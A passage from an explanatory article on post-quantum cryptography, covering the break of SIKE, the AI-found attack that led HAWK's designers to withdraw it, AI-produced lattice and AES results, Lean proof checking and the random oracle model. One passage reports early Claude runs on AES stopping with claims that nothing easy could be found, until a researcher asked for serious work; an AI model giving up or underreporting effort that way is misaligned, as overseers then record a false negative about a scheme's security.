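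3. Bob picks a secret number t. The point P_B + tQ_B determines his isogeny φ_B, which leads to a curve E_B. He publishes E_B, φ_B(P_A) and φ_B(Q_A).
4. Alice computes φ_B(P_A) + sφ_B(Q_A) and uses this point to walk on from E_B. Bob does the equivalent from E_A. They reach the same curve, and a number that identifies it becomes their shared secret.

Because isogenies preserve addition, the point Alice computes in step 4 equals φ_B(P_A + sQ_A). She has found the image of her secret point without learning φ_B.

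SIDH keys are safe to use only once. SIKE, submitted to NIST in 2017, makes keys reusable by adding a Fujisaki–Okamoto-type conversion. *Supersingular isogeny crypto gets practical* (Longa, 2018) reports that the proof for this conversion holds in the random oracle model against both classical and quantum queries.

### The famous problem and the one in the proof

Two different mathematical problems were at stake.

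| | General isogeny problem | SIDH problem |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows | two supersingular curves | two supersingular curves, the degree of the secret isogeny and its values at two known points |
| The attacker must find | an isogeny between them | the secret isogeny |
| Best attack before July 2022 | exponential search | exponential search, making no use of the points |
| Best attack now | exponential search | polynomial time |

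SIKE's security proof assumes that a variant of the SIDH problem is hard. In this variant, the attacker has to find the shared curve from Alice's and Bob's public keys, and the easiest known way to do that was to recover one of the secret isogenies. The public keys contain the images of the points, so the proof had to assume that the problem stayed hard for someone who could see them.

Nobody had proved that the SIDH problem is as hard as the general isogeny problem. A proof would have had to show that a solver for the SIDH problem could also be used to find isogenies without point images. Rainbow had a similar gap, between arbitrary quadratic systems and the special ones in its public keys. The gap was easier to see in SIKE because its designers had deliberately added the point images to the public key.

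### Ten years without a better attack

The fullest case for SIKE came from Craig Costello, a member of its design team. *The Case for SIKE* (Costello, 2021), a talk and paper for the tenth anniversary of SIDH, compared its record with those of older schemes. Three years after Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, a new algorithm for discrete logarithms would have broken the parameter sizes they suggested. RSA faced several faster factoring methods in its first decade, and an attack published ten years after McEliece's code-based scheme reduced the work of breaking it by a factor of 2^11. No improvement in the known attacks on SIDH had required larger parameters, and Costello concluded that its problem was "off to a better start than any other public key problem" he could think of.

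SIKE's estimated security had even gone up. The standard attack lists the curves halfway along possible walks from the starting curve and halfway back from the public curve, until a curve appears on both lists. For the smallest version, each list would have about 2^108 entries, and Costello calculated that even 2^80 units of storage exceed the world's capacity. Soon after NIST's 2017 deadline, Gora Adj and four colleagues argued that designers should estimate the attack's running time with a realistic limit on memory. The SIKE team accepted the argument and made its parameters smaller. The smallest prime went from 503 bits to 434, and the version with a 751-bit prime moved from NIST's category 3 to category 5 without changing size. In 2021, other researchers thought a 377-bit prime would be enough for the lowest level.

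In June 2021, Microsoft offered $5,000 for solving a small instance of SIKE with a 182-bit prime and $50,000 for one with a 217-bit prime. Costello explained that a relevant breakthrough should bring both well within reach, while an attacker without one would need a large but feasible amount of computing.

Bernstein had named SIKE as one of only three second-round submissions that had lost no security since the contest began, but it also scared him "for being too new". Costello answered that a problem's age matters less than how long attacks on it have failed to improve. The strength of that evidence depends on which attacks researchers have been trying to improve. The two-ended search is a generic method that would work in much the same way on other large networks, and it ignores the published points. Ten years without a better search is decent evidence that the general isogeny problem is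 hard, but much weaker evidence that the published points don't help an attacker.

Costello did discuss the torsion points, which are points that give zero when added to themselves a certain number of times. He reported that some specialists felt SIDH would be purer without them, and replied that after ten years "I only see the torsion points as a success". He also cited a paper in which Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny tried many ways of exploiting SIDH's structure without success, though both helped break it a year after Costello wrote.

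### Earlier attacks that used the points

In 2016 Steven Galbraith, Christophe Petit, Barak Shani and Yan Bo Ti showed that SIDH was insecure when someone reused a key. An attacker could send manipulated points, watch whether each key exchange succeeded, and recover the secret using about one exchange per bit. SIKE's conversion stopped this attack because the receiver checks that the sender computed everything honestly. Ti separately found that a hardware fault that disturbed the points during key generation would probably reveal a great deal about the secret. A device can prevent this with a simple check of the points before it publishes them.

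Petit then found an attack that needs only the public key. It uses the point images and the known starting curve, and it works when Alice's and Bob's isogenies have very different degrees. His first version required one degree to exceed the fourth power of the other, whereas in SIKE the two are nearly equal. Later papers widened the range of vulnerable variants, but as Costello stressed in 2021, none of their attacks beat the generic search against SIKE itself. Martindale and Panny had thought it "extremely unlikely" that Petit's attack could apply to balanced parameters.

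Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, said the break was unusual because attacks normally arrive soon after a scheme appears or improve gradually. In a news report reposted by StatNano (2022), he described "essentially no progress for 11 to 12 years", followed by a total break. That is accurate for SIKE's own parameters, but the attacks on unbalanced variants were also progress. They showed that the points could reveal a secret isogeny to an attacker who only listened, and SIKE's safety then depended on these attacks never extending to equal degrees. Sutherland, a number theorist, wrote after the break that the points "have always been a concern for SIDH".

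### A theorem from 1997

The new attack recovers Bob's secret number t a few digits at a time. In the smallest version of SIKE, t has 137 digits in base 3, so there are 3^137, or about 2^217, possible values, which is far too many to try. But an attacker who can tell whether the first few digits are right needs only a few guesses for each group of digits.

Castryck and Decru found such a test by moving from curves to two-dimensional objects. Any two elliptic curves combine into one of these objects, called their product, and there are isogenies between these objects too. For a prime p, about p²/288 objects of the relevant kind are products and about p³/2880 are not. The probability that a chain of isogenies starting at a product will end at another product by chance is therefore only about 10/p, or one in 2^430 for the smallest version of SIKE.

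In 1997, fourteen years before SIDH, Ernst Kani proved a theorem characterising the exceptional chains, which end at a product. The attacker can use Bob's published points to construct a chain that must be exceptional if the guessed digits are right and almost certainly isn't if they are wrong. Castryck and Decru could not entirely rule out a wrong guess passing, but they gave strong reasons to expect this to be extremely rare, and the program worked. They estimate that the basic version of the attack needs about 9b/4 tests for a secret of b digits, or about 308 when b = 137.

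The test also needs an auxiliary isogeny from the starting curve, and the isogeny's degree must be the difference between a power of 2 and a power of 3. This isogeny is easy to find because SIKE's starting curve has simple endomorphisms, or maps to itself. The first version of SIKE used the curve y² = x³ + x, which has an endomorphism that sends (x, y) to (−x, iy), where i² = −1. Later versions used a neighbouring curve with a similar map. Combining such a map with multiplication by integers gives an isogeny of the right degree whenever that degree has the form u² + 4v², which happens often enough for the attack to succeed.

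The first public version of the paper reported longer times than the final one. A forum member, Doge Protocol (2022), relayed the original figures on 30 July in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*.

| Instance | NIST category claimed | First version, July 2022 | Final paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's $5,000 challenge | none | about 4 minutes | 55 seconds |
| Microsoft's $50,000 challenge | none | about 6 minutes | 85 seconds |
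| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 h 19 min | 20 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 h 15 min | 55 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 h 37 min | 3 h 15 min |

The difference came mainly from the software. Castryck and Decru wrote their program for Magma, a computer algebra system whose developers then released faster arithmetic for the kind of finite field that SIKE uses. Castryck and Decru say the slower arithmetic had made their first times roughly four to eight times longer. Others found further improvements, including a way to recover the whole key directly instead of digit by digit.

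Given these times, larger parameters could not repair SIKE. At 2.6 billion clock cycles a second, 3 hours 15 minutes is about 2^45 cycles. Even at a generous million gates per cycle, that makes 2^65 gates, compared with the 2^272 that NIST requires for category 5. Going from the smallest version to the largest multiplies the attack's running time by about 20, but would have multiplied the work of the old two-ended search by about 2^79. For the starting curves that SIKE used, the attack runs in polynomial time under plausible assumptions, so an honest user's computation would grow almost as fast as the attacker's.

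SIKE's security guarantee failed because its hardness assumption was wrong. The attack counts as a break under the security definition, and it stays within the attacker model because it needs only a public key. It is unrelated to a separate side-channel attack on SIKE's software. The reduction is still valid, so anyone who breaks SIKE in the way the theorem describes can also solve the problem named in the theorem. But the theorem guaranteed security only if that problem was hard, and an attacker can now solve it in minutes.

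### A hidden starting curve

David Jao replied on NIST's forum within 15 minutes of the first post, calling the result "legitimate, and very impressive". He pointed to a possible repair that Costello had described a year earlier. The attack seemed to depend on knowing the endomorphisms of the starting curve, so Alice could take a secret walk to a new starting curve and publish only that curve. Nobody else would then know its endomorphisms. Costello had estimated that this would enlarge an ordinary SIKE public key by less than 35% and a compressed one by around 50%, leaving SIKE's keys still very small. Jao warned that the attack's dependence on the starting curve might turn out to be "spurious".

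Follow-up attacks extended the break to any starting curve in less than two weeks. Pope (2023), who helped implement them, recounts the order of events in *Eurocrypt 2023*. A week after the first paper, Luciano Maino and Martindale published an attack they had developed independently. It worked for any starting curve, but it ran in subexponential time, which is slower than polynomial time though far faster than the old search. Damien Robert then showed how to reach polynomial time for every starting curve, and he proved this fully instead of relying on plausible assumptions. On 10 August Peikert told the forum about a two-page paper that claimed this result.

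Robert's method replaces two-dimensional objects with eight-dimensional ones. In two dimensions, the attacker needs special endomorphisms to construct an auxiliary isogeny of the right degree. In eight, multiplication by whole numbers is enough, because every positive whole number is a sum of four squares and the extra dimensions make it possible to use all four. The attacker therefore needs no special knowledge of the starting curve, so hiding its structure doesn't prevent the attack.

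Researchers also tried to disguise the published points or the degree of the isogeny. Tako Boris Fouotsa, Tomoki Moriya and Petit made one such proposal, which Castryck and Decru call interesting but impractical. Alagic and colleagues concluded in their fourth-round report that attempts to patch SIKE either failed or had weaknesses in some cases, and NIST eliminated the scheme.

The loss of SIKE also left only code-based schemes in NIST's fourth round. On the forum, Dan Brown asked whether NIST should invite new key encapsulation schemes, as it was about to do for signatures. Dustin Moody answered that the three remaining candidates could already provide an alternative to lattices, though he didn't rule out a later call for new schemes.

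### Isogeny cryptography after SIKE

The attack works only if the attacker knows the degree of the secret isogeny and can see its values at suitable points. Several relatives of SIDH met both conditions, and Castryck and Decru list B-SIDH, SHealS and k-SIDH among the schemes that lost security. Robert's work completely broke another, Séta.

The general isogeny problem is unaffected because it supplies neither kind of information. CSIDH, a key exchange from 2018, is also unaffected. Its walks commute, meaning that Alice and Bob reach the same curve whichever walk comes first, so neither has to publish extra points. But commuting walks expose CSIDH to a subexponential quantum attack that Andrew Childs, Jao and Vladimir Soukharev had developed for an older scheme of the same kind. SIDH was protected from that attack because its walks don't commute.

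SQIsign, a signature scheme, also survived the attack and later benefited from the mathematics that broke SIKE. Its security rests on the difficulty of finding all the endomorphisms of a given curve, a problem closely related to the general isogeny problem. Before 2022, people usually described an isogeny of large degree as a chain of small ones, which works only if the degree is a product of small primes. *Breaking SIKE* (2023), a set of slides, explains that an isogeny's degree and its values at two suitable points of large enough order are enough to represent it, and calls this the most important by-product of the attack. SIDH should never have published this information, but it is a compact way to write down an isogeny that its owner wants others to be able to compute. SQIsign's designers rebuilt their scheme around two-dimensional isogenies and Kani's theorem, which made signing much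 faster, and it is still a candidate in NIST's signature contest.

Isogeny-based key exchange has also returned. In the forum discussion after the break, John Mattsson pointed out that NIST's contest offered no replacement for non-interactive key exchange, in which two people derive a shared key from each other's public keys without sending further messages. He wanted it for radio networks that can carry as few as 11 bytes in a message. Robert and Pope are on the team behind MIKE, a 2026 scheme of this type. With its smallest parameters, MIKE has an 80-byte public key and takes about 5 milliseconds to compute a shared key on a laptop processor. The smallest uncompressed SIKE key takes 330 bytes. MIKE is much younger than SIKE was when it was broken, and researchers have had only months to study the specific assumptions it depends on.

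## HAWK and the lattice results of 2026: AI systems as cryptanalysts

HAWK is a signature scheme with short signatures, and its security depends on a hardness assumption that researchers had not studied for long. In May 2026 it was the only lattice scheme to reach the third round of NIST's additional signature contest. On 28 July the AI company Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. By early December, AI systems had produced a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem that NIST's main standards rely on, but the attack is far too slow to use. They had also found weaknesses in other cryptography that the companies involved have not named.

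### A hidden grid

A lattice is a regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a few vectors, called a basis, in every possible way. The simplest is the integer lattice, which contains every point with whole-number coordinates. Different bases can generate the same lattice. In the plane, (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate the integer lattice, and so do (2, 1) and (1, 1). Most attacks on lattice schemes amount to solving the shortest vector problem, which is to find the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice. When the basis vectors are long, every known method takes time exponential in the number of dimensions.

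HAWK depends on the lattice isomorphism problem: given two lattices that are the same up to rotation, find the rotation. (Mirror images count as rotations here.) In HAWK one of the two is always the integer lattice. The secret key is a basis B of it, and the public key is a table Q of the inner products of the basis vectors. The table gives their lengths and the angles between them, but not the directions in which they point. For the basis (2, 1) and (1, 1), the entries of Q are

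2·2 + 1·1 = 5, 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 and 1·1 + 1·1 = 2.

An outsider who has only Q sees a grid of unknown orientation and has to line it up with the integer lattice. In two dimensions, trying a few small numbers recovers (2, 1) and (1, 1), or a rotated copy that works just as well. In HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, the lattice has 1,024 dimensions.

To sign, the key holder hashes the message with a random value to get a target, then finds a lattice point close to half of it. With B, this is little more than rounding coordinates. Anyone can use Q to check that the point is close enough.

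Like Kyber, HAWK saves space by using polynomials. The secret key of HAWK-512 is a 2 × 2 table of polynomials with 512 coefficients each, so an attacker faces a special case called the search module lattice isomorphism problem, or smLIP. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) lists a 1,024-byte public key and a 555-byte signature. It also notes that HAWK can sign using only whole numbers, avoiding the floating-point arithmetic that complicates Falcon, but that HAWK's assumptions have had less scrutiny than those behind Falcon and ML-DSA.

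### What HAWK's designers had proved and assumed

A symmetry of a lattice, or automorphism, is a rotation or reflection that maps the lattice onto itself. The integer lattice in the plane has eight: four rotations and four reflections. In 1,024 dimensions, the integer lattice has 2^1024 × 1024! symmetries, and anyone who holds the secret basis can compute them all. People who had only Q knew how to compute 2,048 of them, which cryptographers call trivial.

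HAWK's designers proved, in an idealised model of the hash function, that anyone who can forge signatures can also solve a problem called one-more shortest vector. The solver can request any number of short lattice vectors and must then produce a new one. Applying a trivial symmetry to a vector it already has doesn't count, so the definition needs a complete list of the symmetries that outsiders can compute. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found that the designers' first list omitted a symmetry that anyone can compute from the public key. This broke the original assumption, and the designers added the symmetry to the list for the second round.

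Even with the corrected list, the theorem did not support the sizes HAWK used. Van Gent and Pulles explain in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that the reduction at those sizes leads to an instance of the one-more problem that is trivial to solve. Larger sizes would presumably make the instance hard, but HAWK would no longer be compact. The designers therefore based their security levels on the best known attack on the secret key, as the BIKE and Rainbow teams had done. That attack ran general lattice algorithms on the full lattice.

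Van Gent and HAWK co-designer Pulles also worked out in 2025 what an attacker could do with one more symmetry. If applying the symmetry twice returns every point to its place, it leaves one part of the lattice unchanged and reverses another. In the plane, for example, swapping the two coordinates leaves (1, 1) unchanged and turns (1, −1) into its opposite. The dimensions of the two parts add up to the dimension of the whole lattice, so one part has at most half that dimension, and that part still contains a vector short enough to reveal the key. The attack's running time grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension roughly halves the bits of security.

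Nobody knew of a suitable symmetry. Van Gent and Pulles took their theorem as evidence that finding one is hard, because smLIP seemed hard, but they acknowledged that smLIP might be easier than people assumed. Pulles (2025) presented the work at NIST's standardisation conference that September. In its report on the second round, NIST then encouraged further study of smLIP, while noting that the existing techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to the number systems that HAWK uses. By May 2026, an attacker could learn fairly exactly what to look for from the published literature.

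### A symmetry found in sixty hours

The symmetry Mythos Preview found comes from a simple operation on HAWK's polynomials, which flips the sign of every odd-power coefficient. Earlier attacks on related problems had used complex conjugation, a different operation of the same kind. Straznickas and Weis prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can recover a HAWK-n key by solving a manageable number of shortest vector problems in n/2 + 1 dimensions. Their theorem is a reduction, like those in security proofs, but it helps the attacker. For HAWK-512, the problems have 257 dimensions, compared with 513 for the same algorithm without the new symmetry.

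According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), several copies of the model worked in a sandbox with mathematical software and published papers. Their human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found how to use it. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's price for model access.

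The model then wrote a program that recovers a complete secret key for HAWK-256 in a few hours on one server. HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers offered as a challenge and never proposed for use. Anthropic puts the expected work at 2^38 operations, down from 2^64. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that this pair of figures does not appear in the paper's own table, which lists a drop from 2^62 to 2^38 by one way of counting and from 2^74 to 2^52 by another.

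At the sizes meant for use, Straznickas and Weis reduce the number of gates needed to recover a key from an estimated 2^150 to at most 2^108 for HAWK-512, and from an estimated 2^288 to at most 2^182 for HAWK-1024. These upper limits follow from the proved dimensions. A heuristic estimate gives about 2^81 and 2^147, with exponents close to half the original ones. The old estimates were just above NIST's minimums of 2^143 and 2^272, and even the new upper limits are far below them.

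The attack still takes exponential time, and nobody can carry out 2^108 operations, or even 2^81 at any reasonable price, so larger parameters could have restored HAWK's security, as they could have for Rainbow. But HAWK's sizes go up in powers of two, and the next size after HAWK-512 has a 2,440-byte public key and a 1,221-byte signature, both more than twice as large. The designers could also have moved to a different number system, since Straznickas and Weis identify some in which their construction fails.

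HAWK's guarantee failed in its parameters, as Rainbow's had, but the general assumption behind it survived. *Beyond LWE* (2026) notes that the attack exploits the algebraic structure of HAWK's lattices, not the lattice isomorphism problem as such, and Falcon, which uses similar polynomials in a different way, is unaffected.

### The withdrawal

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and posted it on NIST's public forum on 28 July. Daniel Apon, formerly of NIST's team, replied within hours that he had independently checked the result. Qtonic Quantum (2026) counts about 17 hours from the public post to the withdrawal, though by then the designers had known of the attack for weeks. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) dates the withdrawal of HAWK, the last lattice scheme in the contest, to 29 July, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*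 confirms that the submission team made the decision.

Other researchers were also attacking HAWK at the time. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026), posted on 25 June, had presented an attack that relied on heuristic assumptions. In the forum discussion after Anthropic's announcement, Hengyi Luo described another attack, which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had produced with minimal human guidance. An anonymous preprint of this attack is dated 17 July. It takes a different mathematical approach from Anthropic's and reduces key recovery to an approximate form of the shortest vector problem in 3n/4 + 1 dimensions, or 385 for HAWK-512. That dimension makes it weaker than Anthropic's attack, but it shows that finding such an attack did not depend on one company's model.

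Anthropic called its HAWK result "cryptography research working as intended". There is a good case for this, since NIST runs the contest to find such flaws before anyone relies on a scheme, nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack came in the area where NIST had asked for more work. But HAWK had also passed two rounds of expert review over about two years, and NIST had just promoted it. Then, in less than three days of work, a model supervised by a non-specialist found a symmetry simple enough to describe in a sentence.

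The delay looks less damning because human experts had only about a year to find such a symmetry after June 2025, when Van Gent and Pulles published the theorem that made it valuable. The June 2026 preprint also suggests that the experts were making progress. Still, anyone who had used HAWK because of those two rounds would have overestimated its security by at least 42 bits.

### More people can now attack

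Specialists who already knew the relevant mathematics broke Rainbow and SIKE. In the HAWK case, the necessary knowledge was in published papers, and a model supplied the skill to combine them. Anyone who sets a guarantee's parameters from the best known attack assumes that attackers know about as much as the small group of people who publish. Someone with $100,000 and no background in the field may now be able to go beyond what that group knows.

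Obscure schemes are more exposed than famous ones. LEA is a cipher for low-power devices that has its own international standard. The best published attack on a version with 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found an attack that needs fewer than 2^30 pairs and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* also reports that two Claude models independently recovered the key of the full SpoC encryption scheme with only two queries. A third model found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a key encapsulation scheme, along with a working attack. None of these results affects a widely used system, but they suggest that some designs had remained unbroken mainly because few people had tried.

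Designers can use the same models to attack a scheme before they submit it. If the scheme survived, that would be useful evidence of its security, but the strength of the evidence would depend on how hard the model had tried. When Anthropic first set Claude to work on AES, the runs ended with messages saying that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher, who also was not a cryptographer, then sent a few short prompts asking for serious research and telling it not to change the target. Three days later the model had the central idea for a better attack. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, the recorded result would have been that an AI system found nothing.

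### Running an attack or reading it

The AES attack applies to a weakened version of the cipher. AES-128 repeats the same scrambling step, or round, ten times, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. The best attack on seven rounds dated from 2013. It requires the attacker to guess several bytes of the key and compare intermediate values with a huge table made in advance. Mythos Preview found a way to compute a fingerprint of the data that doesn't depend on one of those bytes, so the attacker no longer has to try that byte's 256 possible values.

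Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, so the net gain depends on how one measures it. The running time falls from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, which makes the attack about 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker still needs 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under the same key. A version that balances data against time lowers the overall complexity from 2^99 to 2^96.3, or by 2.7 bits, and neither version threatens full AES.

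Checking the AES result was much harder than checking the attack on HAWK. To test the HAWK program, a sceptic can generate a key, give the program only the public half and see whether it returns a secret key that signs. The 13-round LEA attack can also be tested by running it. Nobody can run 2^89 operations, so the AES result depends entirely on a written argument. The model took about a week to produce that argument, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it. They had to learn much of the relevant cryptography first, so specialists would probably have been quicker. But specialists are scarce, and models can produce such arguments in large numbers.

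Participants in NIST's forum raised the problem on the day of the announcement. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, who was using AI to help attack code-based schemes, argued that such results should come with either a machine-checkable proof or a demonstration on a smaller version of the target. Apon wanted a common standard for assessing AI-generated claims, because reviewers would otherwise be overwhelmed.

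### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the work of an unreleased Claude model. The most prominent proves that a quantum computer could solve certain problems about structured lattices much faster than previously known, if the lattices are large enough. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards that NIST derived from Kyber and Dilithium, use lattices of this family.

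In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that the best practical attacks ignore the polynomial structure and treat such a lattice like a generic one of the same size. Security estimates for the standards therefore assume that the structure gives attackers little or no help. Earlier work had shown that it helps a quantum attacker when the lattice has rank 1, meaning it consists of a single polynomial block. Kyber's designers chose a higher rank partly for that reason. Five months before the new papers, Bernstein asked in the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) whether attacks that exploit the structure would stay limited to rank 1, and for very large polynomials they have not.

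For a fixed rank, the new algorithm takes about

n^(c·log₂ n) = 2^(c·(log₂ n)²)

operations, where n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial and c depends on the rank. This is called quasi-polynomial time. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent from 64c to 81c, an increase of about a quarter, whereas it would roughly double the exponent of an ordinary exponential attack. As n grows, the new attack must eventually win.

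The formula alone does not show whether the attack is faster than older ones at n = 256, the value used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If c were 1, the attack would take about 2^64 operations, and both standards would be in serious trouble. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) worked out how many operations the attack would actually need. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes CIRG as a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, formed amid rumours that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. Its members used AI models to optimise the attack and made assumptions that favoured the attacker. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, which would put c above 15. The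 older attacks need vastly fewer operations, though still far too many to be practical.

The standards also reach higher security levels by adding polynomial blocks and keeping n at 256, whereas the new attack gains most as n grows. The result matters because it shows that structure can help an attacker in a setting where cryptographers had seen no such large effect. CIRG expects improvements soon but leaves open whether they will ever reduce the computation needed to break a real scheme. It also mentions a separate, non-quantum line of attack on structured lattices, slightly faster than exponential, which builds on an OpenAI result in complexity theory.

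The other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for schemes that use unstructured lattices, which are slower but give an attacker less to exploit. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on those schemes and no better conventional attack on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. It asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each, because a failed search is hard to interpret without these details.

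CIRG advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer operations than the new attack needs. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support, hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems that let engineers replace a scheme quickly. It also urges NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. Ryan tells those who already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, since a hurried change is more likely to expose data than the new attack is.

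Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM, one of these standards, already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare. Most of those connections combine ML-KEM with an older algorithm, so a conventional attacker would have to break both.

### What a proof checker verifies

Nobody can test an attack that takes more than 2^1000 operations by running it, so Anthropic published versions of its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean user states a theorem formally and writes a proof in small steps, and a compact program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the formal statement, regardless of the proof's length or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

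Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The intended theorem requires a, b and c to be positive. People would soon notice this mistake, because no one could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a correct proof of it.

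Xena's survey of OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows that such gaps occur in practice. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the same paper. Comparing a paper's statement with its Lean version can also be laborious. Just to state in Lean the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond the standard library.

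A formal theorem about a quantum attack has to define the lattice problem, the operations the computer may perform and how to count them. If one of these definitions were wrong, the proof could still be valid, but it would prove a different theorem. Martin reports that, for the lattice papers, Lean confirms that the proofs are valid for the formal statements, and AI models compared those statements with the text of the papers. Because of the risk of a mistaken definition, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if a model writes all the proofs.

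The same limit applies to security proofs. A checker can remove nearly all doubt about whether a reduction is valid, but it cannot establish that the security definition covers the attacks that matter, that the assumed problem is hard, or that the running system matches the one in the theorem. The 2022 attack on SIKE did not invalidate its security proof, so Lean would still accept a correct formal version of it.

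### The December announcements

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies do not name the algorithms, but they state that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

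The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which mentioned them in an announcement on 2 December. The companies support the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and are moving up their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities have set the start of 2031 as their goal for the wider change.

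Anthropic published the full HAWK attack and a working program, and an outside cryptographer could confirm the result within hours. This time the companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. That gives defenders time to replace vulnerable systems, but outside cryptographers cannot work out how much security those systems have lost until the companies release the details. In July, Anthropic asked how researchers should respond if a model found a flaw with immediate consequences for real systems, and said that universities, companies and governments would need to work out the answer together.

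## The random oracle model: proofs about a hash function that cannot exist

The security proofs for Kyber, SIKE and HAWK all assume that a hash function behaves like a perfectly random one, which no real hash function does. Cryptographers have known since 1998 that a scheme can have such a proof and still be insecure with every hash function anyone could write. For a long time, the known examples were schemes designed to be insecure. In January 2025, three researchers described the same kind of failure in a type of proof system already in commercial use.

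### A perfectly random function

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input into a 256-bit output. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same output. Many schemes also need the output to look unrelated to the input in every way an attacker might exploit, which is hard to define.

Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, proposed to do without a definition. The designer imagines a random oracle, a public function picked at random from all possible functions. Each new input gets a random output, and anyone who queries that input again gets the same output. The designer proves the scheme secure when everyone, including the attacker, can query the oracle, and then replaces the oracle with a real hash function. Bellare and Rogaway described this replacement as heuristic and claimed provable security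 only within the model.

A random function from 256-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs is too large to write down. Its table would take 2^256 × 2^8 = 2^264 bits, and a typical table of this kind has no description much shorter than itself. SHA-256 fits in a few pages of code. Bellare and Rogaway acknowledged that a real hash function "cannot really be like a random function because it has a short description", but said this had not stopped the method from working.

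### What the oracle makes provable

The model helps because an attacker has to request every hash value, and in a reduction the cryptographer's program, B, supplies them. In a signature scheme like RSA, only the key holder can invert a public function f, and the signature on a message x is f⁻¹(H(x)), where H is the hash function. B tries to compute f⁻¹(y) for a target y by running a forger A and answering its hash requests. For most messages, B picks a random s and sets H(x) = f(s), so it already has the signature, s, if A requests it. For one message, B sets H(x) = y. If A forges a signature on that message, the forgery is f⁻¹(y).

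A cannot detect B's choices, because every answer still looks random. With a real hash function, A computes the values itself, so B cannot choose any of them and the argument fails.

Proofs of this kind cover schemes that are fast enough to use. One earlier provably secure encryption method applied f once for every bit of the message. If f has 2,048-bit outputs, a 1,000-bit message becomes a ciphertext of more than two million bits. Bellare and Rogaway's simplest scheme applies f only once and hides the message with a hash-generated mask, so the ciphertext is 3,048 bits.

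Ran Canetti of Boston University said in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) that it is hard to find a cryptographic application whose security analysis doesn't use the random oracle model. Theorists also still publish new results in it. *Succinct Arguments for QMA in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Chiesa and Hu, 2026) uses only an ideal hash function to construct short arguments for QMA, a large class of problems whose solutions a quantum computer can check.

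### A scheme that fails with every real hash function

A scheme can be provably secure in the random oracle model and still be insecure with every real hash function. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) shows this by constructing a signature scheme and an encryption scheme with this property.

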